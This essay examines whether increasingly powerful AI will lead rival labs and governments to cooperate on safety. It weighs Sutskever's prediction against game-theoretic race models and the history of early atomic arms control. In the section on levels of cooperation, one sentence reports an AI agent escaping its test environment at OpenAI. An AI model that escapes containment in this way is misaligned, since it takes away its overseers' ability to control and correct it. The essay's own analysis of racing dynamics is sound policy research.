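# Will growing AI power push rival labs and governments to cooperate on safety?

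## The prediction and how to test it

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. These frontier labs compete for customers, money and researchers. Governments also compete, above all those of the United States and China. Many of the people involved think the technology could be catastrophic. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2023 the chief executives of all three labs signed a statement that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

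Rivals have sometimes limited dangerous technologies together. Arms control means agreed limits between rivals on building, testing, deploying or using weapons. It relies on verification, which is how each party checks that the others are keeping the agreement. Rivals often fail to reach such agreements, partly because of the security dilemma, in which what one side does to feel safer makes the other feel less safe and respond in kind. For example, a country may buy missiles only to deter an attack, but its neighbour still faces more missiles.

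Ilya Sutskever predicts that once AI is visibly powerful, competitors will collaborate on safety, governments will act and labs will grow more cautious. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024, and then founded a lab called Safe Superintelligence. The physicist Niels Bohr similarly hoped that the atomic bomb would push rival countries to cooperate. Other analysts expect visibly powerful AI to make each side fear its rival more and race harder.

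### What Sutskever said

The earlier statement comes from Sutskever's TED talk, *The Exciting, Perilous Journey Toward AGI*. It was recorded on 17 October 2023, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's notice of the talk, a few weeks before OpenAI's board briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or beats people across most kinds of work. Sutskever said that hardly anyone outside the field had been discussing AGI a year earlier, and that talking to a computer that understood them had changed people's minds. He predicted that each new generation of models would change minds further, and that people would begin to act "in an unprecedentedly collaborative way out of their own self-interest". He cited the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body that leading labs had just set up, as early evidence. He expected competitors to share technical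 information that makes AI safe, and thought governments might do the same.

The fuller version of the prediction comes from a 25 November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. It has three parts: companies that are "fierce competitors" will start to collaborate on safety, governments and the public will want to do something, and the labs will become "much more paranoid" about safety because their own staff will begin to feel the power of what they are building.

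His reason is that future AI is hard to imagine. He compared it to being old and frail, which he told Patel people can discuss but struggle to imagine, soon coming back to a reality in which they are neither. An essay on what AI will do may interest its readers, but he called seeing an AI do it "incomparable". He thinks most people who work on AI cannot picture it either, since today's models make mistakes that hide their strength. In one of his examples, a model fixes a bug by adding a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. He expects attitudes inside the labs to shift when such mistakes stop.

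Safe Superintelligence had planned to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, without releasing any products along the way. By late 2025, this reasoning had led Sutskever to put more weight on releasing AI in steps, so that the world could see it. He may well be right, but the conclusion is also convenient for any lab, because it lets the lab count a product launch as a contribution to safety.

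Sutskever predicted that rivals would collaborate, not that they would limit what they build. He told Patel it would be "materially helpful" to cap the power of the strongest systems, and that "some kind of agreement" would be nice, but he was not sure how to do it. Much of the disagreement about whether he is right comes from confusing his wish for a cap with his prediction.

### The promise to join a rival

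In the TED talk, Sutskever gave OpenAI's own policy as an example. He said that if AGI were very near and another company were far ahead, OpenAI would help that company instead of competing with it.

The written promise is narrower than Sutskever's summary, which left out a condition about values. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and committed itself to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that came close to AGI first, provided the project was "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, and a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The condition about values is the weakest part of the promise because OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival met it. A lab that makes such a promise but distrusts the leader can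 decide that the leader does not qualify and keep racing without breaking its word.

OpenAI has since moved away from this promise. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause as a way of helping others with safety instead of racing them late in development. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, set out a new list without the clause, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, although the company left the old charter on its website. Altman does still expect periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. AI became far more powerful over the same eight years, so OpenAI's retreat from the promise counts against Sutskever's argument. This is weak evidence, though, because OpenAI made the promise alone, when the trigger looked remote, and could drop it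 without anyone else's agreement.

### Five links from power to restraint

For AI's growing power to lead to lasting restraint, five things have to happen in turn: the power becomes visible, people grow afraid, they fear the technology and not only the rival, they agree on restraint, and they keep the agreement. Lasting restraint can be unlikely even if each step is likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five happening is then $0.8^5$, or about 33%.

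AI's power is hard to judge, even when people can see the systems. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that current measurements of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments may reach different conclusions about the same model. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are also likely to dismiss it as science fiction. People also adjust to change, and Sutskever himself told Patel that "we get used to things pretty fast". In late November 2026, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, still headlined a conversation between two AI researchers with the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

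More powerful AI may not frighten people, or people may fear different things. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose blast and fallout anyone can measure. With AI, Dong writes, no one can convince everybody that the worst danger is mass unemployment, discrimination by algorithms or a takeover by superintelligence. Dong adds that governments and companies promote whichever definition of the risk suits them. Two governments can then both worry about AI but have no common danger to negotiate about.

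Most of the dispute is about the third link. People may fear the technology itself, because it could harm everyone no matter who builds it, or they may fear what a rival will do or gain if it gets ahead. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, described the first fear in Shanghai in July 2025. "People cooperate when interests are aligned," he said, as quoted in Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. No country wants AI to take over, so in his view a country that learned how to prevent it would gladly tell the others. Fear of a rival gives a country no such reason to share, and one impressive demonstration can raise both fears at once.

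*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the second fear into a formula. The security of country $i$ facing country $j$ is

$$U_i = m_i - \psi m_j$$

where $m$ is each country's AI capability and $\psi$, a number above zero, measures how much the rivalry matters. Take $\psi = 1$. If both countries gain ten points of capability, neither is any safer than before. If one pauses while the other gains ten, the one that paused is ten points worse off. Both therefore keep going and do less safety work than would be best for the world. The paper justifies this by the timing of the two dangers: defeat by an opponent feels immediate, while loss of control lies in the future. But the formula has no term for a disaster that strikes both countries. It shows what follows if fear of the rival dominates, and leaves open whether it will.

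People who fear the same thing may still not agree on restraint, because they have to settle who stops first and whether the leader keeps its lead. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes several risks of cooperating on safety. Safety research can make a rival's systems more capable, joint projects can expose national secrets, and a partner with access can plant a backdoor, a hidden way into the other side's system.

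Last, the parties have to keep the agreement. If AI is hard to count, compliance is hard to verify, and if a small lead could grow into a decisive one, even minor cheating would be very valuable. A party that suspects cheating may also abandon the agreement without waiting for proof.

### The opposite prediction

Those who expect a race accept the first link, often more firmly than anyone else. They think AI will be so powerful that coming second is intolerable. Some writers believe that the first state to reach superintelligence could dominate the world, and Rendall and colleagues warn that this possibility alone "risks setting off an intense security dilemma and arms race". A breakthrough shows that the prize is real, and each side assumes the other has noticed. Each then speeds up or cuts its testing short, which confirms the other's fears. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress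 on China took the power of AI very seriously and recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to get to AGI first. Altman has made a related point about individuals, writing in a blog post that Euronews quotes that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things".

Racing is also easier to start than restraint, because a state or lab can speed up without anyone's consent, while a mutual limit needs at least two willing parties. A race can start even without powerful AI. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the belief that an adversary is months away from AGI could upset international order, because rivals will act on rumours.

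Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that cooperation serves the self-interest of powerful nations better than racing does. They think a race raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and undermines safety research, and they doubt that the winner could fully dominate the losers. This argument helps Sutskever's case only if the people in charge come to believe it, since his forecast is about what people will see as their interest.

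In Roussel and colleagues' model of two competing states, pausing becomes more attractive the more harmful states think losing control of AI would be, while racing becomes more attractive as they grow more certain that superintelligence is possible. A startling new AI system would plausibly increase both the perceived harm and the certainty. Its net effect on cooperation is therefore hard to predict, because it depends on which of the two effects is larger.

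### Four levels of cooperation

Both predictions could come true if "cooperation" is defined too loosely, because labs might share safety findings while still racing each other. It helps to separate four levels of cooperation by how much each requires participants to give up.

| Level | What rivals do | What they risk or give up |
|---|---|---|
| Talk and crisis channels | Hold summits, sign declarations, keep a line open for emergencies | Very little |
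| Shared safety information | Tell each other about incidents, dangerous behaviour and fixes | Some secrets, and perhaps some help to a competitor |
| Common standards | Apply the same tests and safeguards before releasing a model | Time, money and some freedom of action |
| Checked limits on capability | Hold AI below an agreed level, or slow its growth, and let others verify it | Possibly the lead itself |

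Sutskever's forecast for the labs is mostly at the second level, and the cap he would like is at the fourth. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, is also at the fourth level when rivals do it together. A lab that slows down alone, as OpenAI says it did in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped its test environment, is being cautious but not yet cooperating.

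### What would count as evidence

Rivals making real sacrifices together would strongly support the prediction. They might delay a model, share a secret that a competitor could use, or accept an inspection. These steps should follow demonstrations of what AI can do, and the people taking them should cite the danger of the technology, since labs may also cooperate to please regulators or to shut out smaller firms. The evidence would be even stronger if the arrangement survived one party pulling ahead.

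Evidence for a race would be labs shortening their safety tests or dropping earlier promises after a leap in capability, and governments removing rules and naming the rival as the reason. If AI grew much stronger and labs and governments still only talked about cooperating, that would also count against Sutskever's prediction, or at least against the hope of restraint.

Two parts of the prediction are consistent with both cooperation and rivalry. A government that wants "to do something" might regulate AI, or it might pay for a crash programme to win. A lab that turns paranoid might test its models more carefully, or it might tighten security and tell competitors less. Sutskever also gave no date or threshold of power, so a defender can always reply that AI is not yet impressive enough. The fairest test is probably whether, as AI gets stronger, labs and governments give up more to cooperate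 and their cooperation becomes easier to check.

Summits and declarations are a weak test because we would expect them whether rivals are heading for restraint or for a race. If they have a 90% chance of happening in either case, seeing them should not change the odds. If a checked limit has a 30% chance under restraint and a 3% chance in a race, someone who began at even odds should move to ten to one in favour of restraint on seeing one. These numbers are invented, but a checked limit is stronger evidence than a declaration. Dong describes experts and officials who sign declarations and then watch fierce competition resume "the moment the panels end". On 30 November 2026 OpenAI called for labs to agree on shared limits to superintelligence, but it did not specify the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how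 much smarter than people AI can get*).

Talks are still useful, because a crisis line can stop an accident from becoming a war and negotiations over limits have to start with talking. The absence of talks would also be more informative than their presence, since rivals who won't even talk are very unlikely to let each other inspect their data centres.

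## What game theory says about fear and racing

A lab has reason to slow down for fear of a disaster but to keep going for fear of a rival. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how strong one fear has to be to outweigh the other, but not how strong either fear actually is.

### Two labs that can pace or race

Suppose two equally good labs must each choose whether to pace or race, without knowing what the other will do. If both pace, each gets a payoff of 50, which includes profit, influence and anything else the labs care about. If only one races, there is a 10% chance of disaster; otherwise the racer gets 80 and the other lab gets 10. If both race, the chance of disaster is 20%; otherwise each gets 50. In a disaster, each lab loses $D$, whoever caused it.

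Weighting each result by its probability gives a lab's expected payoff:

| The lab's choice | If the rival paces | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | $50$ | $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1D = 9 - 0.1D$ |
| Race | $0.9 \times 80 - 0.1D = 72 - 0.1D$ | $0.8 \times 50 - 0.2D = 40 - 0.2D$ |

If the rival paces, pacing is better when $50 > 72 - 0.1D$, which means $D$ must be above 220. If the rival races, pacing is better when $9 - 0.1D > 40 - 0.2D$, which means $D$ must be above 310.

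When $D$ is below 220, a lab does better by racing, no matter what its rival does. At $D = 100$, racing gives 62 instead of 50 against a pacing rival, and 20 instead of −1 against a racing one. Both labs therefore race and get 20 each, when they could have had 50 each by pacing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain from mutual restraint. Promises are of little use, because a lab that fully believes its rival's promise to pace still does better by racing.

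Between 220 and 310 the game is a stag hunt, in which restraint is each side's best choice if it is confident enough that the other will also hold back. At $D = 250$, a lab facing a pacing rival gets 50 by pacing and 47 by racing. Against a racing rival it gets −16 by pacing and −10 by racing. If it thinks its rival will pace with probability $p$, it should pace when

$$50p - 16(1-p) \geq 47p - 10(1-p)$$

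which works out to $p \geq 2/3$. A lab that puts the chance at 60% should race, even though both labs like mutual pacing best.

When $D$ is above 310, pacing is a lab's best choice whatever its rival does. At $D = 400$, a lab that paces while its rival races has an expected payoff of −31. If it raced too, the chance of disaster would double and its expected payoff would fall to −40.

So far this supports Sutskever. As AI gets more dangerous, $D$ rises, and the labs move out of the prisoner's dilemma and towards restraint. But more powerful AI is also worth more to a lab that has it alone. If the lone racer's prize rises from 80 to 140 and nothing else changes, racing against a pacing rival gives $126 - 0.1D$, and a lab holds back only if $D$ exceeds 760. For a prize of $P$, the threshold is $9P - 500$. Each extra point of prize takes nine extra points of disaster to offset, because a lone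 racer collects the prize nine times out of ten and causes a disaster the other time. If growing power doubled both the prize and the disaster, from 80 and 250 to 160 and 500, a lab that had been willing to pace alongside its rival would now race.

The larger prize also creates a new kind of game, known as chicken. With a prize of 140 and $D$ between 310 and 760, a lab wants to race if its rival paces and to pace if its rival races. Even if both labs are terrified of the technology, each can gain by convincing the other that it will never slow down, because the frightened rival will then pace.

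### When a security dilemma is mild or severe

States face the same choices with weapons. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis used the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma to work out when states can cooperate. Cooperation is more likely when each side gains more from mutual restraint, loses more from mutual defection, gains less by exploiting the other, loses less by being exploited, or has more reason to expect the other to cooperate. Powerful AI would plausibly increase the losses from a mutual race, which favors cooperation. But it would probably also increase the gains from exploiting a rival and the losses from being exploited, which make cooperation less likely.

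Jervis thought the harm from being exploited is the strongest driver of the security dilemma. A hunter who will starve without food today leaves the stag hunt to chase a rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions, but a well-fed hunter can wait and see. In the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, the two sides disagreed mainly about how bad it would be to come second. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe.

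In the worked example, suppose that $D$ stays at 250 and the prize at 80, but the lab left behind gets −40 instead of 10, perhaps because the winner can dominate it for good. A lab now has to be about 94% sure that its rival will pace for pacing to be its better choice, up from two-thirds, although the technology is no more dangerous. Sutskever's argument therefore depends on what people think AI would do for the winner, as well as on how much they fear AI itself.

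Jervis argued that the security dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack and when a defensive posture looks different from an offensive one. A country can then protect itself without frightening its neighbours. Defensive AI is hard to distinguish from offensive AI, because a model that can find flaws in its owner's software so they can be fixed can also find flaws in a rival's. Whether AI favours attack or defence overall is much less clear, and the answer may change from one model to the next.

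Even rivals who both want restraint can't bind their successors. A government that trusts the other side's current leader may still arm against the next one. Labs have the same problem, because their chief executives, investors and policies also change.

### How racing to finish first erodes safety

Each lab in the worked example has only two choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which each competitor chooses how careful to be. Much of the later work builds on this model.

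In their model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

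A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when $e = 0$ and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when $e = 1$. The size of $\mu$ determines whether skill or risk-taking matters more. When $\mu$ is large, teams usually differ a lot in skill, and cutting corners seldom changes who wins.

The authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Take the case in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. The cost is an extra chance $\varepsilon$ of disaster, but the team bears that cost only if it would have won anyway, which happens with probability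 $1/n$. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

with $s$ capped at 1. The chance of disaster is $1 - s$.

In this formula, extra teams increase the danger because they make each team less likely to win. Each team then worries less about the harm its own carelessness would cause if it won, while the benefit of moving faster stays the same. Greater enmity between teams directly raises that benefit.

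Knowledge of capabilities can make things worse still. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to make up for it. If every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, but it chooses a safety level of only $\Delta/e$, where $\Delta$ is its lead over the second team. At full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.3 takes a 70% risk of disaster, because with more precautions it would risk being overtaken. Putting $\mu = 2$ into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these chances of disaster:

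| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, $e = 1$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, $e = 0.5$ | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, $e = 1$ | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More knowledge and more teams don't always raise the risk. With two teams and both $\mu$ and $e$ at 0.5, the risk is 67% when the teams have full knowledge and 78% when each knows only its own capability. Adding teams can also lower the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because then only weak teams take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

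Enmity in this model is the gap between the payoffs for winning and losing, divided by the gap between the payoffs for winning and disaster. It rises with fear of the rival and falls with fear of the technology. With the worked example's payoffs and $D$ at 250, enmity is $(80-10)/(80+250)$, or about 0.21. Raising the prize to 140 raises enmity to 0.33, and a larger $D$ would lower it again. If AI's power multiplied every payoff by ten, neither enmity nor the teams' precautions would change. Fear makes teams more careful in this model only if the disaster grows faster than the prize.

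In the model, teams also cannot agree to hold back. Each team chooses once and cannot respond to what the others do, and someone always builds the AI.

### Decisive races and desperate laggards

Real races involve luck, so the better team may lose. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. If $k$ is a state's capability minus its safety level, then the chance that state $i$ beats state $j$ is

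$$\frac{\exp(mk_i)}{\exp(mk_i) + \exp(mk_j)}$$

where $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time when $m$ is 1, 65% when $m$ is 6 and 99% when $m$ is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since cutting a corner is more likely to change the result.

Luck also affects whether it is dangerous for rivals to know each other's capabilities. States that learn they are close cut safety sharply, while those that learn they are far apart feel less pressure to do so. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that full knowledge of both sides' capabilities is riskier than each side knowing only its own, but only in highly decisive races, where luck matters little (above about $m = 6$ in their main illustration). Whether labs should tell each other how capable their models are therefore depends partly on how predictable AI progress is. If labs become sure that more computing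 power reliably produces a better model, the race becomes more decisive.

Their historical example is research on nuclear fission. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. As the uncertainty shrank, American scientists began to hide their work and the government spent heavily on the research. This fits the model, but the world war then under way would also explain the secrecy, without any change in decisiveness.

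*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states repeatedly choose whether to deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. In the model, more enmity never makes the race safer. The state that is behind tends to wait if it has no real chance of winning, but if it is hostile and just capable enough to win by taking risks, it will take them. The leader may then take risks too, to finish before its rival causes a disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that fear of falling behind also helped push players into unsafe choices in a laboratory game.

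Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one of their low-enmity examples, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above about 20%, neither deploys it. A safety improvement that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would raise the overall danger, because both states would start deploying that version. Further improvements eventually make everyone safer. Sutskever hopes that rivals will share safety research, but a partial fix could lead a nervous rival to deploy.

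Sharing can also be part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer because each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. But when the rewards of leading are high, this works only if the gap between leader and laggard is moderate.

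Race models differ on whether a close race is worse. Roussel and colleagues find that two states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. When one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other keeps going. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford and colleagues find that two level rivals can be quite careful, since each still has a good chance of reaching a safe version first. The results probably differ because states in the first model choose once between racing and pausing, while those in the second can wait, learn and choose again.

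### Does a race to superintelligence defeat itself?

People who want the United States to race for superintelligence often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept these advocates' assumptions that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. But they argue that these two assumptions make a race self-defeating.

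If superintelligence could overpower a nuclear-armed state, that state has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A government racing to build superintelligence could avoid this danger only if its rivals hadn't noticed what superintelligence would mean, if it could hide the project, or if its rivals thought they might win themselves. If rivals hadn't noticed, there would be no reason to race. A project with enormous data centres is unlikely to stay hidden. And rivals would think they might win only if the race were so close that nobody had time to spare for safety. Spies make the problem worse, because if they can steal the work, the country gains little by racing, and if they can't, a rival has more reason to attack.

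A system able to defeat the world's armies would also be an extreme threat to its own makers if they lost control of it. A decisive advantage probably requires very fast progress, which would leave little time to learn how to control the system. Finally, whoever controlled such a system would have overwhelming power at home, which in the American case could destroy the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

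Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The threshold is this low because winning alone is worth so little. If a lone winner got 9, the threshold would rise to 50%. If it got more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

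Most of the disagreement is therefore about what winning is worth. Someone who expects victory to bring safety and lasting influence will reject the value of 2. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case where racing makes sense. Suppose the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it should build it. Cutting the 20% to 5%, for example through a credible agreement, would reverse the decision.

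Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing changes what the rival does. A government that starts a crash programme because it fears a Chinese one makes the Chinese one more likely. A simple payoff table leaves out this drawback of racing because each side takes the other's choice as given.

I think the Manhattan Trap does weaken the claim that rational states must race.

The stag hunt model doesn't show that rival labs and governments will cooperate, because a stag hunt can also end with both sides racing. The model also barely applies to a lab or government that races for ordinary commercial advantage and doesn't expect superintelligence to conquer anyone.

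### Models from 2025 and 2026

Under ordinary investment theory, it is better to wait when a mistake would be costly and hard to undo. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why rivals may not wait: if they see coming second as an infinite loss, they will strip out safety testing to go faster. This depends heavily on the loss being seen as infinite, because no finite disaster could outweigh it.

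In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Hassabis said "I think so", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. The answers fit both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, since in either game labs would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race.

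In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop a technology until they stop for good, and further development risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, they stop at a definite point. If they find out slowly enough, they may race until disaster is certain. When each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When each has moderate trust that its rival is not a fanatic, they may stop at once or race to disaster. Finding out faster can then do harm, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

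Their later model lets firms slow down and speed up again. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety knowledge advances at a steady speed $g$, as a fraction of the fastest speed at which capabilities can grow. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. A firm's profit grows at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrinks at rate $\beta$ with its rival's. Two values of the danger then mark where the firms' behaviour changes:

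$$(1-g)(\alpha - \beta) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1-g)\alpha$$

Below the lower value, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint pacing is not. Between the two values, both are equilibria. Above the higher value, pacing is an equilibrium but unconditional racing is not. The worked example follows the same order, from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt to restraint.

A bigger prize has a similar effect. With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so a constant danger of 0.9 allows either racing or pacing. Raising $\alpha$ to 3 moves the cutoffs to 1 and 1.5, so the same danger allows only racing. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, so safety research can make restraint easier as well as making the technology safer.

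To pace in this model, the leader has to let its rival catch up, and then the two advance together only as fast as safety does. If the rival keeps racing instead, the leader has given up its advantage for nothing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, slowing down against a rival that never slows lowers the leader's expected payoff by only about 1.5%, but that is still enough to make racing the better choice. The longer a firm can keep a new model secret, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, so when the danger is moderate, pacing can last only if rivals find out about new models quickly.

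This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing more about rivals usually raises the risk, but the two papers are about different kinds of knowledge. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how strong their rivals are and then make one irrevocable choice. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms see what their rivals are doing and can respond. A lab may be tempted to hurry when it knows a rival is close, but seeing that rival slow down may let it slow down too.

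Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how quickly three labs move from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs take 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to serve the labs' joint interests, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%.

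Racing labs go too fast because each bears only part of the danger it creates and each wants to beat the others to a commercial prize. Gan finds that the contest for the prize explains 65% of the gap in catastrophe risk in the main case, averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed. That share falls to 44% when racing instead carries a 25% chance of catastrophe. Fear of the technology could lead labs to take the shared danger more seriously without ending the contest.

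If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so this achieves much less than a rule for all three. Devoting more computing power to safety is also a poor substitute for a slower pace. Raising every lab's share from 5% to 25% cuts the risk from 75% to about 54%. In an idealised version of open source, where labs publish every capability finding immediately, they slow to the coordinated pace because none of them can get ahead. But real labs publish late and keep secrets, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

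These figures are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then works out how strong the contest must be to make them do so. The result shows that a strong contest could explain such a fast race, but not how strong the contest between real labs is.

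### What the models leave out

In most of these models, all players agree about the danger, but real labs disagree about it. Suppose that in the original worked example one lab puts $D$ at 500 and the other at 100. The worried lab paces whatever happens, the other races, and everyone faces a 10% chance of disaster. Rendall and colleagues warn of this "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Far fewer could build a frontier model, but agreement between two labs may still not be enough.

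The worked example also assumes that the labs play only once. If they play repeatedly, a lab that races now can expect its rival to race in the next round. At $D = 100$, a lab gains 12 now by racing against a pacing rival but loses 30 in every later round of mutual racing, so a lab that cares enough about the future will pace. Repetition helps only if the labs expect more rounds, and a disaster or a permanent victory would end the game. The belief that superintelligence will bring permanent victory therefore weakens one of the best reasons to cooperate.

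Governments can change the payoffs by fining those who race. At $D = 100$, if every racer were caught, a fine of more than 12 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and a fine of more than 21 would make pacing best whatever the rival did. If inspectors caught only half, the fines would have to be twice as large. No authority can impose such fines on the United States and China, so they would have to punish each other, and each would need a way to check what the other was doing.

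The models also treat a lab or a country as a single decision-maker. Sutskever expects a lab's staff to become frightened, but frightened researchers may not control the company, and its investors may care more about the prize than the danger. A government may fear losing an election more than it fears AI or a foreign rival.

Most of the models treat beliefs about the danger as fixed, while Sutskever's prediction is about how they change. A frightening demonstration could raise both labs' estimates of $D$ from 100 to 250 and turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Each lab would still race unless it was at least two-thirds sure that the other would pace, so it would also need to know that its rival had seen the demonstration and drawn the same conclusion. A public demonstration is more likely to give both labs that knowledge than a secret one inside a single lab.

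## The atomic bomb and the race that followed, 1944 to 1957

The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 showed every government what an atomic bomb could do. It frightened citizens and officials, and within a year the United States had proposed handing its atomic bombs to an international body. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes this as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race in a new technology. The proposal failed, and by the end of 1957 the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 6,000 nuclear weapons between them.

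### Bohr's case for openness

Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and learned of the British and American bomb project when he reached England. He took his worries to British Prime Minister Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to President Franklin Roosevelt that August. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) reproduces parts of the memoranda he wrote at the time.

Bohr argued that "any temporary advantage, however great" might matter less than a permanent danger to everyone. Countries could be safe only if nobody was preparing bombs in secret. That required open science and international control over every major technical enterprise, including military ones. No great power had ever accepted anything like this, but Bohr thought the danger was great enough to give countries with little else in common a reason to work together. He wanted the Allies to consult each other before anyone used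 the bomb.

Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the suggestion to tell the world about the project. Their agreement of 19 September 1944, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), also called for enquiries into Bohr's activities.

In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, sent the government the Franck Report. They opposed a surprise attack on Japan and suggested first showing the bomb to representatives of many countries in a desert or on a barren island. They expected other countries to overcome the American head start in three or four years. Without an agreement, they wrote, the nuclear arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". They also thought other countries would be reluctant to trust the promises of a country that had built such a weapon in secret and used it without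 warning. A panel of four senior scientists replied that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

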